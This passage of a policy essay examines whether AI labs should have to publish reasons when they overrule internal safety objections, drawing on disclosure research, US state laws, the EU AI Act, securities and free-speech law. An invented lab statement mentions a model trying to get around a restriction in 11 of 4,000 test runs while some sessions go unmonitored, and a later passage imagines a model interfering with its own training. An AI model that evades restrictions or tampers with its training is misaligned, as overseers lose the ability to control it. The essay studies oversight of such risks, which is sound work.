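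Yet boilerplate can be informative when a company changes it. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their previous ones. Companies usually repeat what they wrote last time, so an edit suggests that someone had a reason to make it. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their text least, and bet against those that changed it most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) more than the shares' risk would explain. Changes in the annual reports also predicted later profits and bankruptcies.

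Share prices did not move until months after the companies filed the altered reports, when the news came out some other way. Professional investors with money at stake had overlooked differences that a computer could find by comparing two public documents, much as British shareholders had overlooked bad explanations.

This is encouraging for documents that a lab publishes repeatedly, such as the risk reports Anthropic has promised every three to six months. If one report said that a model "cannot" do something and the next said that it "is unlikely to", a reader comparing them would know what to ask about. Comparison works less well for a reply to a single objection, which has no earlier version. A company that knows people are comparing its reports may also try harder to keep the wording the same.

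### How specific are AI companies' promises?

AI companies have published few replies to internal objections but many promises about how they will manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and how it decides what risk to accept. One researcher scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and others checked the scores. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

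| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is reckless. But a framework combining the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so the companies could be much more specific by adopting commitments that at least one of them has already made. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

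A company can more easily give vague reasons when its promises were vague. If it promised to pause "as appropriate", it can later say that a pause was not appropriate, and no reader can show that it broke its promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

The scores have several weaknesses. They measure what a company wrote, not what it does. xAI, for instance, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests. A company also earns credit for describing a process, even if the process is bad. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

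### What went with specific explanations

In these cases and earlier ones, the most specific explanations usually responded to someone's objection or complaint. Priti Patel was replying to an official who had specified which evidence was missing. OpenAI explained its sycophantic GPT-4o update after users had complained and the company had withdrawn it. A board that departs from the UK code knows which provision it has to discuss, but often nobody has argued that the departure will do harm at that particular company. Naming the issue is not enough to get a specific explanation, as the reply from Reuters shows. When an objector gives reasons, readers can recognise an empty answer more easily because they can see what it leaves out.

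Explanations also tended to be better when a reader could reject them. The US Park Service's explanations grew from a stock phrase to thousands of words over the decades in which courts began to send back poorly explained rules. British shareholders could vote against directors but rarely did so over a bad explanation, and members of the public who read the EU database can't send a statement back. AliExpress wrote good explanations anyway, perhaps because a seller who understands the problem can fix the listing and keep selling.

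Later checks against other evidence exposed problems that reading the published statements alone would have missed. The FRC discovered undisclosed departures by comparing companies' claims with their actual arrangements. Trujillo and colleagues compared the EU database with the summary reports that the same platforms publish twice a year. X reported about 388,000 actions taken after users flagged illegal content, but had sent the database no statements about them. Snapchat had sent 1.76 million such statements but reported only 2,961 actions.

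None of these studies isolates the effect of an objector, a powerful reader or a later check, and the three often occur together. Companies with good reasons also find it easier to be specific. Arcot and colleagues note that a company with a convincing reason could put it in the annual report at almost no extra cost, so a vague explanation may mean that the company has no convincing reason. That inference is weaker for AI labs, which sometimes have legitimate secrets to keep.

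In the earlier example, a lab's leaders launch on schedule although the safety committee wanted monitoring switched on first. The two statements below are invented examples of the reasons they might publish. The first would satisfy a loosely worded duty to publish reasons.

> Safety is central to everything we do. Our leadership carefully considered the safety committee's recommendation alongside a wide range of other inputs. Following a rigorous review, we concluded that our safeguards are appropriate and that the benefits of release outweigh the risks. We will continue to follow the situation closely.

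The second explains the same decision.

> On 2 March our safety committee advised us to delay release until we could monitor every session in which the model runs code. We now monitor about 70% of them and expect to reach 100% by 6 April. We are releasing the model on 9 March. In testing, it tried to get around a restriction in 11 of 4,000 runs, and the committee is concerned that we would miss such attempts in unmonitored sessions. We accept those figures. Until 6 April, unmonitored sessions will have no internet access, which we think limits the possible damage. The committee disagrees, because the model could still delete a customer's files. We expect a competitor to launch this month, and that influenced our decision. If we miss the 6 April date, we will stop the model from running code in unmonitored sessions.

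The first statement would fit any release by any lab and omits the committee's recommendation. The second gives readers a date to check and a promise to hold the company to. It also reveals a weakness in the decision, because the company has no answer to the point about deleted files. Leaders who had to write the second statement might fix that problem first.

A lawyer would still prefer the first version, because attackers could learn from the second that 30% of sessions are unmonitored, and anyone suing the company could use its admission about its competitor. The lab could send the exact percentage to an outside reviewer and publish the rest, but the published text would still contain the admission.

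### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model could write either statement in seconds. Until recently, a detailed explanation was some evidence that a person had thought about the decision, because it took effort to write. Now a company can have a model write a fluent account of the background, reason, risks and precautions, as the FRC asks, or an equally fluent case for delaying the release. Obvious boilerplate might disappear without the reasons becoming any more honest. Leaders who leave the writing to a model might also think less about their decision, if Liu's finding about judges who delegate their reasons to clerks also applies to delegating them to machines.

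Brandes tested automatic checks on invented decision records with deliberate faults. The checks could detect whether a record had an entry for each question, but a reader had to judge whether an entry was specific to the case. Nobody could tell from the record alone whether the entry was true. He concludes that requiring a field gets it filled in but doesn't ensure that the question is answered.

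Readers can use language models too, to compare a new statement with earlier ones or find points it fails to answer, but so far this is less reliable than it sounds. Ranucci and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to match platforms' rules to the EU's categories, and a single human reader agreed with only about 30% of its matches in a test sample. That reader may also have made mistakes, and newer models would probably do better. Even a model that made no mistakes, though, would have only the published text to work from.

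Facts from outside the text are harder to invent without getting caught. A model writing the second statement would need a source for the 70%, the 11 runs and the 6 April date. If it made them up, the company's test logs would show they were false, and members of the safety committee could say so if they were free to speak. The committee could also say whether the statement had described its objection fairly. But if the leaders had left out the sentence about the competitor, the statement would have read just as well, and nothing in the test logs would have revealed the omission.

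## How close do current laws come to such a duty, and could they go further?

No law in the United States or the European Union expressly requires an AI lab to disclose that it overruled a safety objection. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require the largest labs to write about the dangers of their new models, but in most cases a lab could comply honestly without mentioning that its staff had advised against the release.

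| Law | Start date | What the lab must produce | Who can read it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Summary of risk assessments | Public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Summary of risk assessments | Public | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Summary of risk assessments, yearly audit report | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
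| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Justification for accepting the risk | EU regulator, with a summary for the public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

Under the core provision of California's SB 53, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large lab must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks", their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. These requirements cover what the lab found, but not why it released the model or who disagreed.

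A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would not have met this definition.

California requires a lab that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law doesn't require a lab to explain why it rejected the advice of the people who apply the framework.

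The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A lab whose safety committee had opposed a release could not claim that the committee supported it, but the lab could probably still write that "we concluded our safeguards were adequate", because its leaders had reached that conclusion.

The law gives employees more information than it gives the public. According to FindLaw, which reproduces the employment part of the law, a large lab must let staff who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. The lab must update the employee monthly on its investigation and "the actions taken", and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring might have received such updates if they had used this channel and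 the danger was serious enough. But the lab could tell an employee that it had finished its investigation and taken no action, without giving a reason.

The law protects these employees if they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can fix the problem. This part of the law doesn't cover reports to journalists. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. From January 2027, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to publish anonymous, combined information about employees' reports every year. The public may therefore learn that employees complained, but not which company or model they complained about.

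### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's. The original would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given judges a standard for assessing a lab's reasons, and US law otherwise has no such standard.

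The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same summaries as California's law, so labs can leave overruled objections out of them. The Act has no section on employees' reports, although New York's general employment law protects some whistleblowers. But it creates an office that can issue regulations and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" to improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to make labs respond publicly to their staff's objections. A lab would reply that the law's examples, such as information about past incidents, are much more modest.

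Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to such a duty. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". The lab must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

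One of those requirements is that the lab follow its own framework. If leaders go ahead with a release after staff warn that it would break the framework, an auditor who agrees with the staff would have to report the breach and the reason for it. But if the framework lets leaders reject their safety committee's advice, as OpenAI's does, rejecting it is not a breach and the auditor has nothing to explain. The auditor must also assess how far the lab empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance, and might mention in that assessment if leaders often ignore them.

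Illinois and New York can both fine a lab for breaking its own rules, so a lab can reduce its risk of a fine by writing a flexible framework. The fines are also small for a company as large as Anthropic, which began trading in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The largest state fine for one violation is 0.0002% of that. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a safety researcher or an injured member of the public can't use either law to demand an explanation.

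### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with making weapons or loss of control over a model. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and Meta refused to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign to face less paperwork and legal uncertainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

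The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a measure called "Reasons for proceeding". It requires a company to give the AI Office, the EU regulator for these models, a detailed justification for accepting the risks. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding, and describe how it decided to proceed. The AI Office may let a company send the rest of its report up to 15 business days late, but not these reasons.

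Whether the company has to mention an overruled objection depends on what counts as describing how it made the decision. Under the code, the description includes whether outsiders' input informed the decision. The code does not mention staff here, but its glossary treats any list after "including" as a minimum. If OpenAI's safety committee had recommended against a release, an account that left this out would be a poor description of how OpenAI decided. A company could reply that it only had to describe its procedure, such as who met and which documents they read. The AI Office could challenge that reply, because companies must also keep track of their "key decisions" about risk and show them to the office on request.

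The public sees much less. A company publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary can describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The report is due when the company puts a model on the market, so a model kept for internal use may never require one. The EU therefore collects reasons for every major release but leaves most of them unpublished, while Illinois will publish reasons only when a lab has broken a rule.

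### Will Congress override the states?

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits can still weaken one.

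The more serious threat came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would also have written existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the 269-page draft as freezing state laws on AI development while requiring audits of the leading labs twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

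A state duty to publish reasons would probably count as a law on AI development, so a freeze like this would block it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) wrote in December that the midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Congress could include a duty to answer safety objections in that standard, or leave it out and stop states from adding one.

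### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft were already listed. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts through false statements or half-truths, but it doesn't generally forbid silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule merely because a company left something out.

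Boeing's case shows how a company can face securities charges for reassuring the public when its own experts are worried. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The next month Boeing said the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a continuing safety problem in its flight-control software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Boeing with misleading investors, and Boeing paid $200 million to settle without admitting or denying the charges.

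Even a sincere opinion can mislead investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents a company files to sell shares, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful when its lawyers have advised the opposite. Investors would assume the company had a better basis for its opinion. But Kagan added that the company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would take a legal risk if it told investors it believed a model was safe when its safety leaders had formally concluded otherwise, but it could probably leave out one tester's doubts.

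Securities law also requires companies to disclose some internal disagreements. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must report the resignation and describe the disagreement within four business days. It must also publish any letter the director sends about the resignation and give the director a chance to dispute its account. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard announced that Tom Perkins had left its board without saying that he had resigned over how the company investigated boardroom leaks. The Securities and Exchange Commission ruled the next year that the company should have disclosed the reason.

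An Anthropic director who resigned because the CEO had overruled the safety staff could therefore force the company to disclose the dispute. This is the nearest thing in US law to publishing an objector's own words, but it covers only directors who resign. If the head of safety resigned for the same reason, the company would not have to disclose it.

These rules exist to protect investors, so a warning that a model might harm strangers matters under them only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors often would if the company could lose its main product after an accident, and they can sue for far more than a state's fine. But the easiest way to comply is to say little about safety, while a duty to give reasons is meant to make companies say more.

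### Would a US duty be compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Judges often apply strict scrutiny to laws that do this, a test few laws pass. The government must prove that it has a compelling purpose and could not achieve it with a narrower rule.

*Zauderer* (1985) set an easier test. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's purpose, which in that case was preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or too burdensome.

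In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this test to a California law about clinics that opposed abortion. The law made licensed clinics post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. The Court said it was not questioning established health and safety warnings.

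*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the hardest precedent for a duty on AI labs, because it comes from the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California argued that the companies were only describing their existing policies. The court disagreed, finding that when a company explains what it counts as hate speech, it reveals its opinion on a heated political question. The court applied strict scrutiny and ordered the lower court to block that part of the law. California later agreed not to enforce it.

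A lab could make much the same argument. Whether a 1% chance of disaster is acceptable is a matter of opinion, and people disagree fiercely about it. A law that made the lab publish its critics' case would also force it to spread a message it rejects. In 2023 the same appeals court blocked a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators doubted that the chemical caused cancer. A safety objection might rest on equally disputed science.

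The state could answer that the lab would be reporting facts about its own conduct. In the invented example of the lab that launched before its monitoring was ready, the test results and the date of the safety committee's advice are facts. Even "we launched because a competitor was about to" is a factual claim about the company's motives, though it describes a judgement. US lenders have had to give rejected applicants their reasons for decades, and this is not generally seen as the government dictating lenders' views. Unlike California's social media law, the duty would not make a company discuss subjects chosen by legislators, because its own staff would have raised the issue.

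The burden of complying also matters. In 2022 a federal appeals court blocked a Florida law that made platforms give users a "thorough rationale" for every post they removed, partly because large platforms remove millions of posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and called for a fuller analysis, but it accepted that courts should ask how burdensome individual explanations are. A lab that overruled a few formal objections a year would find it hard to claim the same burden.

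Newer rulings on disclosure laws are mixed. In November 2025, the appeals court that decided *X Corp.* temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report how climate change threatened their finances, but let a companion law on measuring their emissions proceed. The court did not explain the difference, though the split fits the idea that requiring numbers is legally safer than requiring assessments. The next month, xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law during the case.

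A court would therefore probably uphold a requirement to disclose that a safety committee objected, what it asked for and whether the company did it. A court would be much more likely to strike down a requirement to explain why the risk was worth taking, particularly in California, where most of the labs are. The state would have a strong interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would need to show that a narrower rule, such as one requiring companies to disclose only the facts, would not be enough to protect that interest.

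### Secrets and confidential filing

A lab's reasons may include trade secrets, which the US Constitution protects as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the government disclose safety data from pesticide makers. It held that a company could claim compensation if the government broke a promise to keep its data secret. A company that submitted data knowing the government might publish it had no such claim, because it had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell its product.

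States have limited freedom to make companies disclose trade secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. The companies had spent heavily to keep their recipes secret, and the court did not think that permission to sell a legal product was a fair exchange for that secrecy. An AI lab could make the same argument about its training methods, but it could usually explain why it overruled a safety objection without revealing how it built the model.

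The three state laws let labs redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lab has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule would probably defeat most trade-secret challenges to a duty to publish reasons. It would work less well when the objection itself is sensitive, for example because it describes a way around a safeguard that staff have found and the company hasn't yet blocked.

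Filing the reasons confidentially with a regulator would avoid most of these problems. The EU's AI Office receives the full justification, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Labs in New York and Illinois will send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. A regulator's files can leak, but filing is still much less risky than publication.

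Confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court considered a California law that made online businesses assess how their products might harm children and give the state their reports on request. Although the reports would have stayed confidential, the court found that the state was probably compelling speech, because businesses had to write down opinions about harm that they might not otherwise have expressed. In 2011, however, the appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's claim that reporting its holdings confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech. Those reports contained lists of shares, so this case also suggests that courts accept required disclosure of facts more readily than of opinions.

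## What would a workable duty look like?

Others have already proposed parts of a duty to answer safety objections. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. That October, Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had left OpenAI, and the policy writer Dean Ball called on labs to publish their safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop good safety standards while outsiders have to rely on a company's private judgement.

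These proposals would help employees speak and outsiders see evidence. A law that also made the lab answer internal safety objections would have to specify what triggers the duty, what the answer contains, when the lab writes it, who can read it and who checks it.

### What triggers the duty

The narrowest trigger for the duty is a formal recommendation against deployment by a safety body, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It has a date and is hard to confuse with ordinary argument. But the company decides who sits on the body and what to ask it, so leaders could avoid the duty by appointing agreeable members, asking which safeguards to use instead of whether to release the model, or abolishing the body in a reorganisation.

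Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin's news site that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

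The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Nobody disputes the newspaper's report that senior staff in existing teams now handled subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The disagreement is partly about whether people who split a team's work but report to the same boss are still a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. If so, a danger that spans subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to interfere with its own training, might not clearly be anyone's responsibility below Jain.

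There is no public evidence that OpenAI reorganised the Preparedness team to avoid objections, and the company has moved safety staff around before. It created a mission alignment team in 2024 and later transferred the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. But if a law had covered only objections from "the Preparedness team", it would now be unclear whether the law applied to anyone.

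A law can avoid this problem by applying the duty to objections from people who do a particular job, instead of people on a particular team. Each lab would give a regulator the names of the people who advise on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and report any change within a week. If a lab named nobody, an objection from anyone who had tested the model would trigger the duty.

A wider trigger would be a written objection from any one of these reviewers, even if the rest of the safety body disagrees. This would protect a specialist who is outvoted by colleagues. Leaders could evade it by leaving known sceptics off the list, or by persuading a reviewer to raise the problem in conversation instead of in writing. The lab should therefore finalize the list before testing begins and ask every reviewer in writing whether they object to the deployment as planned and, if so, what would remove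 their objection. A reviewer under pressure could still answer "no", but would have to sign that answer instead of keeping quiet.

The trigger open to the most employees is a petition. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so a threshold of 10% of them would mean at least 20 signatures. A petition spreads the risk of retaliation among those who sign, and it suits general alarm like that reported by Axios in November 2026. But leaders could keep a model secret from most of the staff, and employees who own shares may not want to sign. Twenty signatures are also weaker evidence than one good test result, so a petition might require only a written reply from the board, not the full published file that a reviewer's objection would require.

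Formal recommendations and reviewers' written objections could both trigger the full duty. Any other employee could ask a listed reviewer to adopt their objection, which would filter out minor complaints without letting management choose which objections count. If the lab deployed the model before answering an objection, it would legally count as overruled, so leaders could not avoid the duty by failing to reply.

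### What the answer contains

The file should begin with the objection, written by the person who raised it, in no more than a page or two. Anthropic set a precedent when it published its internal reviewers' text alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), so readers did not have to rely on the company's paraphrase.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review in which Claude, the company's own AI model, criticizes the report's misalignment assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Claude raised one of his own worries, that a company which knows what it will measure may improve the measurement rather than the model. Anthropic can still keep its employees' criticism private.

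The lab's answer should follow the objection and address factual claims separately from judgements about acceptable risk. It must also give readers enough evidence to find mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, relying partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. A sentence such as "our staff survey supports this conclusion" would have hidden all three problems. A lab that cites a survey or a test should state the question, the number of people or attempts, and the result.

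The lab should also list the alternatives it rejected, starting with whatever the objector asked for. The others will usually include a shorter delay, a release to fewer customers, or a version of the model without the disputed ability. If leaders have to explain why they rejected each alternative, they may find one that would work.

Finally, the lab should name an event that would make it reverse the decision, and a date when it will check. Such promises are easy to revise later. Mowshowitz expects that if a lab's model technically crosses a risk threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that a lab may sometimes relax its rules with good evidence, but thinks the bar should be much higher when a decision is pending. A law could require the lab to publish any change next to the original wording and explain the reason for it.

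In the United States, a law would have to treat some of these items differently, because courts are more likely to let the government require labs to publish facts than opinions. The law could require a lab to publish what the objector asked for, whether the lab did it, and the relevant test results. The regulator could publish the objection, so that the lab would not have to spread its critics' case. To encourage labs to add their reasons, the government could bar people from using those reasons against them in lawsuits, as federal law does with official conclusions about air crashes. Labs could still withhold their reasons, so this version would be weaker than a full duty but probably easier to defend in court.

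### When the lab has to write it

A reply to an objection can affect a release only if it is written beforehand. Since leaders reconsider most readily before they commit to a launch, the lab should record before the final tests which results would make it wait. If an objection arrived, leaders would then write their final answer, send it to the reviewer a few days before deployment, and publish it on the day of deployment. This needn't delay the release if the objection arrives before the last week. For a model used only inside the lab, the deadline would be the day the lab gives it wide access to its systems.

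Publishing the reasons months after release would protect more secrets, but customers and governments would meanwhile be using the model without knowing about the dispute. The lab could still delay publishing the objector's full text in some cases, for example until engineers had fixed a weakness it described.

Labs would need an emergency exception, because a company may have to replace a faulty model within hours. US agencies have a similar exception that lets them issue a rule without the usual proposal and public comments if they have "good cause" and say why. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them, most often by citing good cause. Some of these were real emergencies, and in others Congress had set a deadline. But if labs used their exception for a third of important decisions,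 it would no longer be limited to unusual cases.

An emergency exception for labs could cover only changes that reduce a danger, such as a security fix, a new safeguard or a return to an older model. The lab would then publish its answer to the objection within three days of the change instead of beforehand. A competitor's launch would never count as an emergency, since one is nearly always imminent.

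### Who can read it

Full publication gives outsiders the most to check, but attackers could learn from it how to get past a safeguard. At the other extreme, a lab could send everything to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish only totals, such as six objections in a quarter, two of them overruled. Publishing only totals would suit internal models that competitors do not know about. But the lab with the most outspoken staff would look the most dangerous, and readers could not judge whether either decision to overrule was sensible.

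Redaction is a compromise, and METR's work with Anthropic shows how much it can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

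That is a respectable reason for secrecy, since helping competitors move faster could increase the risk to everyone. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart.

The public version of a report can also give a different impression from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used other figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative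 than "less than two".

The public sentence was true according to Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the doubt. That doubt mattered because the company's policy includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress in its threshold for automated research. As the policy states, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress. A law could let labs remove details but not uncertainty, and require someone who has read both versions to confirm that the public one gives the same impression.

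METR already makes a useful statement about redactions. It has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the text noted it. A published answer to an objection could carry a similar statement, signed by the reviewer rather than the lab.

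### Who checks the answer

A reviewer might ask whether the lab answered an objection, whether the answer meets the objection, or whether the decision was right. An official with a list of objections could confirm within an hour that each has an answer. Judging whether an answer meets the objection requires some technical knowledge and a careful reading of both texts. Only someone who can examine the model and its safeguards is likely to be able to tell whether the decision was right, and even then the evidence may not settle it.

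METR's review of the February risk report shows why these checks should stay separate. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Since Anthropic was right but had not shown it, a sensible response is to order a better explanation rather than withdraw the model.

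The table compares five possible reviewers.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Good on reasoning, poor on AI | High | Months or years | Can order a new answer |
| Regulator | Depends on whom it can hire | High, if industry does not capture it | Days or weeks | Whatever the law grants |
| Auditor | Good on records and procedure | The lab usually pays | Usually yearly | Can report a failure |
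| Board committee | Varies, but can see everything | Answers to the owners | Days | Can stop a release |
| Outside experts | High | Often need the lab's permission | Weeks or months | Mainly publicity |

A board committee has the quickest access and the most power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In 2026 the committee added Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop the practice of training models on human feedback. But the Foundation also holds a large stake in the company, so a delayed release could cost it money. Boards may also not use their powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not.

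A regulator would be more independent but would have to compete with the labs for a small number of experts. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. After joining the Foundation's board, he agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at the Center. OpenAI's committee therefore gained an expert evaluator who can no longer evaluate models for the government.

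The regulator could still do the first two checks with a small staff, because neither involves repeating the lab's tests. It could pay outside experts to examine the hardest decisions, and auditors could confirm once a year that the lab had asked every listed reviewer the two questions. Courts would hear appeals and cases about false statements.

The remedy should depend on which check the answer fails. If there is no answer, the regulator could delay the release until leaders write one, which they can do in a day. If the answer doesn't address the objection, the regulator could order a new one within ten working days and fine the lab for each day it is late, using a percentage of turnover so that the fine matters to a large company. If experts think the decision was wrong, they would publish their finding and the lab would have to reply. A regulator that could block a release because experts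 disagreed with the decision would be running a licensing system, which needs different powers and many more staff.

### How well METR's reviews worked

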